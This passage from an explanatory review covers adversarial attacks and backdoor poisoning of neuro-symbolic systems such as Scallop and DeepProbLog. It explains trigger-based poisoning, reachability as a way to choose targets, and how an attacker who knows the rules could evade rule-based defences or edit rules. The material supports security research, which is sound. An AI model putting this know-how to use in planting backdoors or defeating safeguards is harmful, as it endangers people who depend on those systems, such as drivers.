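A low success rate can also mean that the attack was weak. Scallop discards improbable proofs, so the attacker's calculation leaves out concepts that appear only in those proofs. To check whether extra proofs might help an attacker, Richards and colleagues repeated the tests with only one proof per answer. The results barely changed. For the system trained with k = 3, the ASR for sums of three digits went from 6.6% to 6.2%. They don't report attacking the digit reader directly, which would bypass the program and be a stronger check.

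The advantage persisted with less training data. With a quarter of the examples, both kinds of system were 97.8% accurate at counting the 3s and 4s in three images, and the attack removed 12.0% of the plain network's accuracy but 7.5% of Scallop's. With a twentieth of the examples, the losses were 26.7% and 9.5%.

Scallop was also more robust to image corruption that was not designed as an attack. Richards and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption to the digit images, including fog, rotation and motion blur. In the five-image counting task, the plain network lost 27.8% of its accuracy, and the Scallop systems lost about 14%.

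### Leaves, spoken words and photographs

The advantage under attack disappears in tasks where the program uses predicted concepts to look up a class. In one task, the network predicts a leaf's shape, margin and texture, and the program uses them to choose among 11 classes. In another, the network predicts up to six phonemes (units of speech sound) from a recording, and the program matches them to one of 13 short words. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the network predicts 11 concepts such as "has wheels" and "is animal".

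| Task | System | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf identification | Plain network | 86.3% | 60.0% | 34.5% |
| Leaf identification | Scallop | 80.9–85.0% | 67.9–78.6% | 18.2–26.0% |
| Speech | Plain network | 86.2% | 66.4% | 29.0% |
| Speech | Scallop | 84.8–87.7% | 81.0–86.9% | 11.1–16.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain network | 77.2% | 97.2% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scallop | 70.8–71.5% | 94.3–97.3% | 1.9–4.1% |

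The ranges cover different values of k. Rows for different tasks can't be compared, because the attacker's limits differed. On leaves, a limit of 0.03 per pixel reduced the models' accuracy to zero, so Richards and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.007.

In the speech task, Scallop with k = 15 was slightly more accurate than the plain network on clean recordings (87.7%) but much less accurate under attack (13.2%). With k = 20, it narrowed the accuracy gap between majority and minority speaker groups from 6.5 to 2.6 percentage points. A system can therefore become both fairer and easier to attack.

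On CIFAR-10, the attack defeated every system. The plain network kept 2.2% accuracy under attack, while Scallop kept 1.9% with k = 1, 4.1% with k = 3, 2.5% with k = 5 and 2.9% with k = 10. Richards and colleagues write that the plain network kept a higher accuracy, but in their figures this is true only for k = 1. None of these differences matters in practice, since random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time.

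The choice of concepts may explain why they gave so little protection on CIFAR-10. Richards and colleagues looked for the smallest set of shared concepts needed to distinguish all ten classes, which left little redundancy. In their knowledge base, a cat differs from a dog only in having retractable claws, a deer from a horse only in having antlers, and a truck from a car only in having a trailer. An attacker who changes one concept can turn one valid description into another. By the measure Chen and Zhao use for their neural probabilistic circuits, the smallest difference between two of these classes is one attribute, so even their redesigned classifier could not tolerate a single error.

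A lookup through concepts isn't always a weakness. Richards and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sitawarin and colleagues in which an intermediate symbolic representation made a system harder to attack, although the system used a second neural network rather than a program to turn that representation into the answer.

The leaf results also show that a test with random corruption can be a misleading guide to robustness under attack. The Scallop system with k = 5 was the most accurate leaf classifier under 19 kinds of corruption, at 61.6% against 60.2% for the plain network, but the least accurate under attack, at 18.2% against 34.5%. On CIFAR-10, Scallop lost about the same share of its accuracy to corruption as the plain network did, but ended with a lower accuracy because it started from a lower one.

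Even on clean images, Scallop's confidence was in some cases a poor guide to its accuracy, so distrusting low-confidence answers may not be a reliable way to catch attacks. Richards and colleagues grouped answers by confidence and recorded the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group. In the five-image counting task, the gap was 32 percentage points for the plain network and 65 to 68 for Scallop. They attribute such gaps to Scallop's output probabilities, which need not add up to 1.

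### The Pathfinder shortcut

In the Pathfinder task, a system must decide whether a line connects two dots in a 32-by-32-pixel image. The Scallop version has one output per pixel for whether a dot is present and 1,984 outputs for connections between neighbouring pixels. The program is meant to check whether a chain of connections links the dots.

Richards and colleagues plotted these outputs over the images and found that they did not match the real dots and lines. For every image, the network output a circuit of connections in the same region and switched a single dot on or off to produce the answer. In effect, the network classified the image by itself, and the program only passed on the result. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this reasoning shortcut, because Scallop scored 72.7% and 73.4%, close to the plain network's 72.6%.

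The attack removed 71.3% of the plain network's accuracy, but 97.1% of Scallop's with k = 1 and 99.0% with k = 3. Richards and colleagues limited the attack to only ten steps because the Scallop systems ran slowly. They conclude that models that take such shortcuts are more vulnerable to attack, even when they are just as accurate.

A plausible mechanism is that an attacker only has to change whether the network reports one dot. But the experiment does not show that the shortcut is the cause. The Scallop and plain systems also differ in their outputs and in how those outputs produce an answer, and the researchers did not compare a Scallop system that had learned the shortcut with one that had learned to find the real dots and lines. A direct test would train the second kind of Scallop system with labels for the dots and lines, then attack both kinds under the same limits.

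The results from other tasks are also inconclusive. Scallop did well with digits, where a network that reads each image separately has little room for shortcuts, which fits the researchers' conclusion. But it did worse than the plain network on leaves and speech, where they report no shortcut. Shortcuts may therefore be one of several causes of vulnerability. The Pathfinder experiment gives clear evidence for one part of the transparency claim, since anyone who plots the symbols can see that something is wrong before an attacker exploits it.

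### Training with rules and attacked images

The Scallop systems had no special defences, but other researchers have used symbolic knowledge to build defences. *NeuroShield* (Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi, 2026) added rules to adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images as well as clean ones. It used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 types of sign. One main network feeds a classifier for the type of sign and separate outputs for attributes such as shape, colour and icon.

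The rules are soft constraints that link each type of sign to its attributes. If the network gives the predicted type a probability p, and the attributes that this type should have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the degree to which it obeys the rule is

T = min(p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … / p, 1),

where the weights w₁, w₂ and so on set the importance of each attribute. The penalty is −log T. Suppose the network predicts "stop" with a probability of 0.9, but "octagon" with only 0.3 and "red" with 0.8. If both weights are 1, T is 0.24 / 0.9, or about 0.27, and the penalty is about 1.3. Raising "octagon" to 0.98 and "red" to 0.95 removes the penalty. A further term rewards the network for spreading its confidence over types of sign with the same attributes.

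Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues tested PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step and is usually weaker. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.03.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.7% | 36.7% | 25.5% |
| Clean images, with rules | 97.9% | 38.3% | 19.9% |
| Clean and FGSM images | 96.4% | 46.7% | 34.1% |
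| Clean and FGSM images, with rules | 98.2% | 63.1% | 42.7% |
| Clean and PGD images | 7.0% | 44.3% | 39.7% |
| Clean and PGD images, with rules | 98.5% | 65.8% | 56.0% |

Without adversarial training, the rules barely helped against FGSM and made the network more vulnerable to PGD. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues conclude that symbolic logic alone is not enough for robustness, and their results support this, at least for rules that act only during training.

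The rules did help when the researchers combined them with adversarial training, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The headline gain of 17.35 percentage points under PGD is the difference between the 56.0% in the last row and the 38.65% of a network trained only on PGD images. That network recognised 4.5% of clean signs, and adding clean images to its training raised this only to 7.0%. It probably failed to train properly, since it recognised attacked signs far better than clean ones. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues suggest that the strong attacks distorted what it learned about clean images.

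A classifier can remain accurate after adversarial training against changes of this size. In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) trained a network this way, without rules, on 12 types of sign from the same benchmark, an easier task. It was 93.7% accurate on clean images and 71.8% accurate under attack. The table's rows for FGSM training are therefore a more reliable guide to what the rules add, because both networks recognise clean signs well. In those rows, the rules raised accuracy by about 16 points under FGSM and 9 points under PGD.

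*NeuroShield*'s introduction describes a symbolic module that flags contradictions, such as a "stop" sign that is not octagonal, but the tested method applies its rules only during training. An attacker therefore has no rule to evade, and one who knows the trained weights knows everything that determines the classification. How far the accuracy figures can be trusted depends on the strength of the attacks, and the paper doesn't state how many steps PGD took. A variant trained against much larger input changes scored 74% under FGSM but only 25% under PGD, which shows the risk of relying on a weak attack.

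### Checking the answer against the rules

Other defences keep the rules in the running system, so that a manipulated answer has to agree with other evidence. Gürel and colleagues built a pipeline that adds detectors for features such as shape, colour and content to a main traffic-sign classifier. Some rules state that a feature is sufficient for a type of sign, and others that it is necessary. Each prediction and rule has a weight, and the pipeline outputs the answer with the greatest total weight.

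Suppose an attack makes the main classifier report a stop sign, but the shape detector finds no octagon. If the classifier's weight is 2 and the weight of the rule "a stop sign is an octagon" is 3, "stop sign" has a total weight of 2 and "not a stop sign" has a total weight of 3. The pipeline converts these totals into a probability of e² / (e² + e³), or about 0.27, for a stop sign, so it rejects the classifier's answer. A sufficiently confident classifier could outweigh these rules, so they are not hard constraints.

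Gürel and colleagues report that the pipeline raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 43.1% to 71.8% under PGD-style attacks with a limit of 8/255, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.4% to 98.3%. On physically altered stop signs, accuracy rose from 5% to 87.5%. The pipeline also improved accuracy under ordinary corruption, from 57.6% to 72.4% when the contrast changed, but only from 76.2% to 78.1% in fog.

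In these tests, however, the attacker had full knowledge only of the main classifier and did not design the changes to fool the shape and colour detectors too. Gürel and colleagues also had the attacker train an imitation of the whole pipeline and attack that, and they report that the pipeline remained more robust than the classifier alone. This takes some account of the rules, but an imitation may miss weaknesses in the original. A stricter test would let the attacker use the detectors, the rules and their weights to search for one change to the image that fools enough components at once. The researchers' proof that the pipeline can outperform the main classifier assumes that the components' errors are independent, but such an attacker would try to make the components fail together.

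Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, did test an attacker who knew the rules. Their classifier can give an image several labels, and the rules describe how the labels relate: a cat is an animal, a motorbike is a vehicle, and a vehicle is not an animal. The system uses the rules in training and then again at the time of use, when it rejects any image whose labels violate them too strongly. For "a cat is an animal", the violation is

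P(cat) × (1 − P(animal)).

If an attack on a picture of a motorbike raises the score for "cat" to 0.9 and leaves the score for "animal" at 0.1, the violation is 0.81, and the system can reject the image. The researchers set the rejection threshold so that it would also reject about 10% of the ordinary images they used to choose it. That would be a serious drawback in a system that has to act on every image.

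An attacker who knows the rules can include the violation in the attack's objective and try to reduce it. Raising "animal" to 0.95 reduces the violation above to 0.045. But if "vehicle" is still at 0.9, the image now breaks the rule that a vehicle is not an animal. The attacker then has to lower "vehicle" as well, and also "motorbike", because a motorbike is a vehicle. Melacci and colleagues found that an attack of this kind could bypass the defence, but only with a larger change to the image.

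They leave open how hard it would be for a real attacker to discover the rules. In many applications it would be easy, since everyone knows that cats are animals and that stop signs are red octagons. A defence that depends on keeping such facts secret is unlikely to last. *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes an automated attack that searches a graph of relations between labels for the smallest set of labels that must change together, and then looks for an altered image that changes them all.

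Tests in which the attacker ignores the rules can therefore make a defence look much stronger than it is. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) argues that a proper assessment must use attacks that respect the domain's constraints, because a system can detect attacks that violate them, and those attacks pose no risk.

The camera and LiDAR check that Hallyburton and Pajic propose has not yet been tested this way. Their attacker evades checks on single objects, partly by keeping each object's size realistic, but does not account for the relations in the scene graph.

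An attacker who knew about the graph could require the attack to leave all of the graph's relations unchanged. This would limit how far the van in the researchers' example could move relative to the truck behind it. The attacker might get around the limit by moving both vehicles together, which could preserve their order but still give the car a false picture of the road. Whether such an attack could still cause a crash depends on how precisely the graph records distances. Finer relations than "close to" and "far from" would leave less room for an attack, but they would also produce more false alarms, because the camera's graph relies on a model's estimate of depth from a flat image. The researchers warn that noisy or incomplete graphs can lead to wrong conclusions.

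## Attacks through poisoned training data

Developers often train systems on data that other people collected or labelled, and those people can attack a system before anyone uses it. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger to some of the training images and labels them falsely. A plain network can learn to connect the trigger directly with the false label. DeepProbLog derives its answer from concepts, so the trigger must make the network output a wrong concept that leads, under the rules, to the answer the attacker wants, and the attack should fail if no such concept exists.

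Corallo and colleagues tested this in what they describe as the first systematic evaluation of backdoor attacks on neuro-symbolic systems.

### The same attack on two kinds of system

The researchers built pairs of systems that differed only in how they produced an answer. Both systems in a pair used the same encoder, the part of the network that processes the image, and learned from the same data with the same settings. The plain system then produced the answer with another trained layer, while DeepProbLog used concepts and a program.

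In two of the four tasks, the system received an image of one handwritten digit and a second number as plain data, and had to output their sum or product. In the third, it received an image of a clothing item and the name of another item, and had to identify the one in the image. The rules allowed only items that suit the same season as the named item and go on a different part of the body. The fourth was a driving task from rsbench, in which the network predicts 21 concepts from a traffic scene and the rules choose among the actions forward, stop, left and right.

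The second number and the second item of clothing are the context. The attacker knew nothing about the model and could not change the context or the rules. They could only add a trigger to 10% of the training images and change those images' final labels.

Corallo and colleagues used four kinds of trigger: a small visible patch (BadNet), a slight warping of the image (WaNet), a faint pattern spread across it (FTrojan) and a fake reflection (ReFool). FTrojan failed to plant a backdoor in the arithmetic tasks even in the plain networks, so those results don't show whether the rules protect against it.

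In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular answer. The attack success rate (ASR) is based on test inputs that the system classified correctly without the trigger and whose correct answer was not already the target. It is the share of these inputs that the trigger redirects to the target. With the BadNet trigger, the averages over five runs were:

| Task | Attacker's target | ASR, plain network | ASR, DeepProbLog |
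|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 | 0.999 | 0.079 |
| Addition | 13 | 0.999 | 0.101 |
| Multiplication | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Multiplication | 24 | 0.807 | 0.100 |
| Multiplication | 13 | 0.599 | 0.000 |
| Clothing | Bag | 0.999 | 0.816 |
| Clothing | T-shirt | 0.994 | 0.588 |
| Driving | Forward | 0.979 | 0.973 |
| Driving | No action | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| Driving | Forward and stop | 0.997 | 0.000 |

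The poisoned systems' accuracy on clean images stayed within three percentage points of the unpoisoned systems' accuracy, so ordinary tests would probably not have revealed the attack. The plain network's two lowest rates seem to come from runs in which the attack failed completely. For the product 13, the spread between runs is consistent with three complete successes and two complete failures.

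The first and third rows show how much the rules matter. In both, the attacker needs the network to report the digit 0. When the numbers are added, this makes the answer 0 only if the other number is also 0, but when they are multiplied, the answer is always 0, so the rules of multiplication offer no protection.

In the driving task, "no action" and "forward and stop" never occur in the original data, so the systems could learn them only from the attacker. The rules blocked "forward and stop" because it is contradictory, but they allowed "no action" because no rule requires the car to do anything. A rule requiring at least one action in every scene would have fit all the clean data and blocked "no action" too. No such rule could block "forward" or "stop", which are correct in many scenes.

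Corallo and colleagues report that DeepProbLog was more robust than the plain networks on average. But this average depends on the researchers' choice of targets, and an attacker can choose the weakest one. The weakest target is the product 0 for a multiplication system and any action that the rules permit for a car.

### Reachability

The researchers explain these differences with a quantity they call reachability. The reachability of a target t is the largest share of inputs that any one false concept could send to t:

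R(t) = max Σ π(c) · [the rules derive t from z and c], summed over all contexts c,

where the maximum is over all concepts z, and π(c) is the share of inputs that have the context c. The square bracket is again 1 if the rules do so and 0 if not. Anyone who knows the rules can calculate R(t) without training a model or carrying out an attack.

In the multiplication task, suppose the digits 0 to 9 are equally common as contexts. A false 0 gives the product 0 with all ten, so R(0) = 1. The product 24 can come from 3 × 8, 4 × 6, 6 × 4 or 8 × 3, but each false digit works with only one other digit. For example, a trigger that makes the network output a 3 succeeds only if the other digit is 8, so R(24) = 0.1. No two digits have the product 13, so R(13) = 0.

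The measured rates for DeepProbLog follow this pattern closely:

| Target product | Ways to produce it | Reachability | ASR, BadNet | ASR, WaNet | ASR, ReFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 × any number | 1 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.913 |
| 24 | 3 × 8, 4 × 6, 6 × 4, 8 × 3 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.088 |
| 1 | 1 × 1 | 0.1 | 0.082 | 0.011 | 0.047 |
| 81 | 9 × 9 | 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.036 |
| 13 | None | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

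When Corallo and colleagues compare reachability with attack success rate (ASR), they report an average ASR of only 0.766 for the product 0. This average includes FTrojan, an attack that failed on this task. Without FTrojan, the average is 0.958.

The published figures don't quite follow the paper's definition of ASR, which affects how the smallest rates should be read. If the context is 0, every product is 0, so the definition excludes all such inputs when the target is 0. Yet the breakdown by context counts 1,033 of them. If the other figures also include inputs whose correct answer is the target, a trigger with no effect would score the target's natural frequency, which is 0.19 for the product 0, 0.04 for 24, and 0.01 for 1 and 81. FTrojan's rates on these targets were 0.190, 0.038, 0.011 and 0.010, as expected if its trigger failed. The large contrasts between systems still hold, but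 WaNet's rates of 0.011 and 0.010 probably mean that it had no effect on those targets.

The rules may also have weakened these attacks during training. If a poisoned example has the label 1 and the other number is 7, no digit can produce that label. DeepProbLog therefore gives the label a probability of zero whatever the network predicts, and the example can't push the network towards any particular digit. Only the examples in which the other number is 1, about a tenth of the poisoned examples, can train the network to classify the trigger as a 1. For the label 24, about four tenths of the poisoned examples can push the network towards a digit. This would explain why WaNet had some effect on 24 but none on 1 or 81, although the researchers did not test the explanation.

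Clothing shows the same pattern. The rules allow a T-shirt with four of the ten possible items (trousers, sandals, sneakers and a bag). The reachability would be 0.4 if all ten were equally common, but the four compatible items were more common among the test inputs, which raises it to 0.605. This is close to the 0.588 that BadNet achieved. The attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time with each compatible item and never with the other six.

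Designers can use reachability to find which answers their rules leave vulnerable, and attackers can use it to pick a target. An attacker who doesn't know how common each context is can assume all contexts are equally common, although in the T-shirt example this would underestimate the chance of success by about a third.

Reachability limits the success rate only if the trigger makes the network report the same false concept in every context. If the false concept could vary with the context, the limit would often be much higher. When the task is to add two digits, for example, a false 4 gives the sum 13 only with a 9, and a false 5 only with an 8, so R(13) = 0.1. Corallo and colleagues do not calculate the limit for a false digit that changes to suit the other digit, but it can be found by counting the possible pairs. The sum 13 would be reachable whenever the other digit is between 4 and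 9, which is six of the ten contexts instead of one. When the task is multiplication, the limit for 24 would rise from 0.1 to 0.4, while 13 would remain impossible.

A single trigger couldn't do this in these experiments because the encoder receives only the image. An attacker might do it by planting several triggers, one for each false digit, and choosing among them after seeing the other number. The study did not test such an attack. The only targets safe from it are those that no combination of concepts and context can produce.

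### What the encoder learns when the target is blocked

A network may learn a trigger even if the attack rarely succeeds. Corallo and colleagues plotted the encoder's internal representations, in which images that the encoder treats as similar lie close together. In DeepProbLog, the triggered images formed a separate cluster whether or not the attack succeeded. The cluster was visible with only 1% of the training data poisoned, a smaller share than in the plain network. The researchers conclude that the rules do not stop the encoder from learning the trigger, but can stop the false concept from producing the attacker's answer.

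The cluster alone is weak evidence, since a visible patch would make the encoder's outputs similar even if the encoder had not linked the patch to any digit. The attack success rates (ASR) are better evidence. With 2% of the data poisoned and the sum 13 as the target, DeepProbLog's ASR was 0.084, most of the way to its limit of 0.1. The plain network's was 0.059, about the rate expected if the trigger had no effect. So the trigger had begun to affect DeepProbLog but not yet the plain network.

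When the target sum was 0, the attack succeeded on 96.6% of inputs in which the other number was 0 and on none of the rest. A sum of 0 requires the network to classify the image as a 0, and the encoder does not receive the other number. It must therefore have classified about 97% of all triggered images as a 0. If a triggered image shows a 6 and the other number is 7, the system then answers 7 instead of 13. Only about a tenth of the images show a 0, so roughly 87% of all triggered inputs would get a wrong sum. Corallo and colleagues do not report this figure, but it follows from their results. The overall ASR is below 10% because the system rarely gives the attacker's target sum.

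A system can therefore have a low targeted ASR and still fail almost every time the trigger appears. In the driving task, the rate of 0.000 for "forward and stop" means the car never produced this pair of actions. The rate doesn't show whether the car chose the right action instead.

Named concepts would help an inspector who had a triggered image, because the trace would show a 0 next to a picture of a 6. But unlike a reasoning shortcut, a backdoor doesn't affect ordinary images, so an inspector who doesn't know the trigger may never see an image that reveals the backdoor.

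### When any wrong answer will do

An attacker may not care which wrong answer a system gives. In an untargeted attack, the ASR is the share of correctly classified inputs that the trigger turns into errors of any kind. Corallo and colleagues gave each poisoned example the next label in order, so that a sum of 13 became 14. In the table, each cell gives the rate for the plain network and then for DeepProbLog:

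| Task | BadNet | WaNet | ReFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.984 / 0.926 | 0.556 / 0.864 | 0.820 / 0.832 |
| Multiplication | 0.798 / 0.516 | 0.833 / 0.006 | 0.912 / 0.127 |
| Clothing | 0.997 / 0.783 | 0.983 / 0.738 | 0.976 / 0.763 |
| Driving | 0.946 / 0.957 | 0.441 / 0.429 | 0.832 / 0.815 |

The rules made almost no difference in the driving task, but they reduced the success rate by about a fifth in the clothing task, where some of the false labels conflict with the context.

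The rules of addition also can't block the attack, because nearly every false label is consistent with them. Suppose the image shows a 5 and the other number is 8. If the attacker changes the label from 13 to 14, DeepProbLog can fit this label by reading the 5 as a 6. The same false reading works whatever the other number is. Only images of a 9 cause difficulty, because there is no digit 10. The researchers' charts show that the poisoned system's answers shifted by one in this way.

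With the WaNet trigger, DeepProbLog was much easier to attack than the plain network, with attack success rates of 0.864 and 0.556 respectively. The plain network's rate varied widely between runs, while DeepProbLog's hardly varied. In tests of six warping settings on separate data, DeepProbLog was the more vulnerable system in five. The gap was large for weak warping and nearly disappeared for strong warping.

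A likely reason is that DeepProbLog has less to learn. It only needs to learn that the trigger raises the digit by one, and the program then gives the false sum in every context. The plain network has to learn how the trigger changes the answer for many combinations of digit and number. The built-in rule may make the attacker's version of the task easier to learn, just as it does the correct version.

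Multiplication was the only task in which DeepProbLog did far better with all three triggers. Corallo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible answers, which makes it hard for the attack to find false labels that fit the rules. The arithmetic supports this. If the image shows a 3 and the other number is 4, the correct product is 12 and the false label is 13, but no digit multiplied by 4 gives 13. More generally, adding 1 to a multiple of a number gives another multiple only if that number is 1. Nearly all the false labels were therefore impossible, and the network could not learn from them.

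A better-informed attacker could avoid this problem by changing the label from 12 to 16, which is the correct product if the network reads the 3 as a 4. The attacker would need to know the multiplication rule and see the other number, which would be easy for someone who supplies the training data. The study didn't test this attack, so its results for multiplication may reflect a poor choice of false labels more than the strength of the rules.

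DeepProbLog's protection in the arithmetic and clothing tasks also depends on the program receiving unaltered context. In a deployed system, the second number might come from another image or network that the attacker can influence. The driving task has no separate context, and its rules blocked only the self-contradictory target. Corallo and colleagues suggest adding trusted context to such tasks to reduce the number of false answers an attacker can produce. For a car, this context could perhaps be a map of traffic light locations.

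The study covers only one neuro-symbolic framework and small tasks with one image each. The researchers note that an attacker who could also poison concept labels might get past the rules. The idea of reachability should apply to other systems that use hard rules on predicted concepts, because it depends on the rules and the contexts rather than on how the network learns. The success rates may differ in those systems.

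### Rules that apply only during training

Semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks ordinarily use their rules only in training, so the rules can help only by making the trigger harder to learn. Four bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology examined whether they do. One of the supervisors, Andrea Agiollo, also co-authored the DeepProbLog study. The theses are small projects and define attack success rate (ASR) differently, so their figures can't be compared with one another or with those for DeepProbLog.

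Becerra Merodio (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, studied semantic loss on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The attack used a visible patch to make the network report a moustache. The full set of 50 rules included several that conflict with this, such as "a person with a moustache does not have the attribute 'no beard'". More than 80% of the faces have that attribute, so the false label usually broke a rule. Becerra Merodio also tested a set without any rules about moustaches and a set with only those rules. ASR is the share of triggered images in which the network reports a moustache:

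| Rules used in training | Weight of the rules | ASR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.82% | about 77% |
| 48 rules, none about moustaches | 0.2 | 99.47% | about 77% |
| 4 rules, all about moustaches | 0.2 | 99.89% | about 77% |
| All 50 rules | 0.2 | 68.13% | about 77% |
| 4 rules, all about moustaches | 2 | 41.91% | 73.09% |
| All 50 rules | 2 | 9.40% | 63.15% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on present attributes and the accuracy on absent ones, so guessing would score about 50%. Rules that didn't mention the target gave no protection, which fits the results for DeepProbLog. The four relevant rules had an effect at the higher weight but failed at the lower one, perhaps because the software adds up the penalties, which gives a small set of rules little influence.

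The lowest ASR came with a large drop in balanced accuracy, of about 14 points. It may also overstate the protection, because a network that rarely predicts moustaches at all would have a low ASR, and Becerra Merodio does not report how well the heavily constrained network recognised real ones. The 68.13% is also uncertain, because it comes from a single random seed and the rate was still fluctuating when training ended. Across nine versions of the patch, the rate ranged from 68.13% to 78.23%, so the figure in the table is the lowest of the nine.

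In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Networks Against Backdoor Threats*, Hamar (2025) found that the quality of the rules matters more than their number. The network described 20 kinds of animal by 45 attributes, and the attacker used warped images to make it report an imaginary animal that has both hooves and flippers and can fly. Hamar generated one set of rules from attributes that tend to occur together, and another of about 500 rules from attributes that seem to imply others. The attack remained effective against both. Hamar then checked the second set by hand and cut it to about 300 rules, and only this third set clearly reduced the attack's success.

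The automatic method could produce bad rules from rare attributes. If only two animals in the data eat insects, one big and one small, it may produce one rule that insect-eaters are big and another that they are small. Even the checked rules failed to protect the network when the attacker poisoned more of the training data. A designer therefore can't rely on a large set of rules generated from the data for protection.

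The other two theses studied Logic Tensor Networks. In *Towards Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Data Poisoning Backdoor Attacks*, Guranda (2025) attacked a network that learns to recognize digits from pairs of images labeled with the sum of their digits. The attacker put a patch on the first image and changed the label to the sum that would be correct if that image showed a 1. If the images showed a 4 and a 5, for example, the label became 6 instead of 9. Such a label is consistent with the rule of addition, so the rule does not exclude it.

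The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the network classifies as a 1. A small patch in the corner reached only 12%, but larger or more central patches reached between 89% and 100%, with accuracy on clean sums of 90% or more. When both images had the patch, the ASR was 0%, but in one of these setups the network still gave the attacker's sum, 2, in 45% of cases. It had learned that the two triggered digits add up to 2 without learning that each is a 1, so the attacker's labels had produced something like a reasoning shortcut.

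With two-digit numbers, five of the nine setups reached an ASR of 100%, but their accuracy on clean sums was 20% or lower, so a developer would have discarded those models. Three others combined an ASR of 97% with clean accuracy of at least 90%. Guranda used one seed and did not attack a plain network on the same sums, so we can't tell from the thesis whether the logic made the attack easier or harder. Guranda also reports one result as 93%, 89% and about 100% in different places.

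Chiru (2025), in *How Robust Is Neural-Symbolic Model Logic Tensor Networks Against Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, studied attacks that alter the training images but leave their labels correct. These attacks are harder to notice because checking the labels reveals nothing wrong. The attack success rate was at most about 15% when the task was to find the remainder after dividing one digit by another, and the effect on addition was negligible. When the attacker also changed the labels, the success rate for remainders rose to about 75% (another part of the thesis gives 70%), while the rate for addition stayed low.

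The attack did more damage to addition by lowering accuracy on clean sums. With the labels left correct, accuracy fell from 95% to 50% in one of Chiru's comparisons, although the thesis summary puts the loss at roughly 35%. Either loss would show up in an ordinary test on clean data.

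## Attacks on the concepts, the rules and the translation between them

In the poisoning experiments on DeepProbLog, the attacker could change only the training images and their final labels, which is also possible with a plain network. The rules processed the resulting false concepts, but the attacker did not change the rules. A neuro-symbolic system has a new entry point only where an attacker can influence something that a plain network lacks, such as concept labels, rules, stored facts, the reasoner's workload or the translation of text into logic.

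According to Corallo and colleagues, Manoj Parmar's *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026) argues that neuro-symbolic systems are not inherently safe, and divides their attack surface into five layers: neural perception, symbolic knowledge, reasoning, orchestration and data. Orchestration usually means the software that coordinates the other parts, for example by deciding when a language model calls a solver. In the self-driving car, an altered image would be an attack on perception, an edited rule an attack on knowledge, and a false label an attack on data. The list helps a defender decide where to look, but it doesn't show whether an attack on any layer would succeed or how hard it would be.

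The evidence differs greatly from one part to another:

| Part under attack | Does a plain network have it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept predictions, through images or final labels | It has the same weakness | Demonstrated in experiments on Scallop and DeepProbLog |
| Concept labels | No | Argued; Corallo and colleagues leave the test for future work |
| Rules and stored facts | No | Argued, from who can change them |
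| The reasoner's workload | No | Argued, from its worst-case cost |
| Translation into logic | No | Argued, from errors that a solver can't detect |

### Concept predictions and concept labels

An attacker who alters an image or plants a trigger changes the concepts that the network predicts. The rules are applied only after that prediction. They may block the answer the attacker wants or let it through, and in Teso's two-digit example they turn one wrong digit into two wrong digits.

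Developers add concept labels to prevent reasoning shortcuts, but this also gives attackers something else to falsify. Corallo and colleagues suggest that an attacker who could poison both concept labels and final labels might get past the reasoning layer, because the false concepts would be logically consistent with the false answers.

In the multiplication task, suppose the attacker wants the trigger to produce the answer 1. With control of only the final labels, about nine tenths of the poisoned examples do not train the network, because their labels are impossible. With access to concept labels, the attacker can label every triggered image as the digit 1 and set each final label to match, for example 7 when the other number is 7. Every poisoned example then trains the network, and a developer who checks the training data against the rules finds no violations.

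The attack would be more dependable and harder to notice, but the target's reachability would still limit its success rate.

An attacker could also falsify the concept labels and leave the final labels correct. If the attacker labels pedestrians as red lights, the correct action is still "stop", so the trained car stops when it should and a developer who checks only the actions finds nothing wrong. The fault appears when someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights. This would be a deliberately planted reasoning shortcut. Corallo and colleagues raise the theoretical possibility that an attacker could exploit such shortcuts to corrupt the reasoning while keeping the output consistent with the rules.

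Methods that need few concept labels give each label more influence. If a prototype is the average of five labelled examples, one false example moves it about a fifth of the way towards the wrong concept. If there is only one example, an attacker who supplies it controls the prototype completely. But a developer can check five images per concept, which is impractical with thousands.

Marra and colleagues warn that developers who use pretrained models to find and name the concepts may inherit mismatches in meaning from those models. An attacker who tampered with a pretrained model could presumably introduce such mismatches deliberately, though plain networks built on pretrained models face a similar risk.

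### Rules and stored facts

A small edit to a rule can affect every decision. In the earlier dashcam example, the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" gave a probability of 0.905 for stopping. If an attacker changes "or" to "and", that probability falls to 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and the car drives on. The attacker doesn't need to poison any data or know anything about machine learning.

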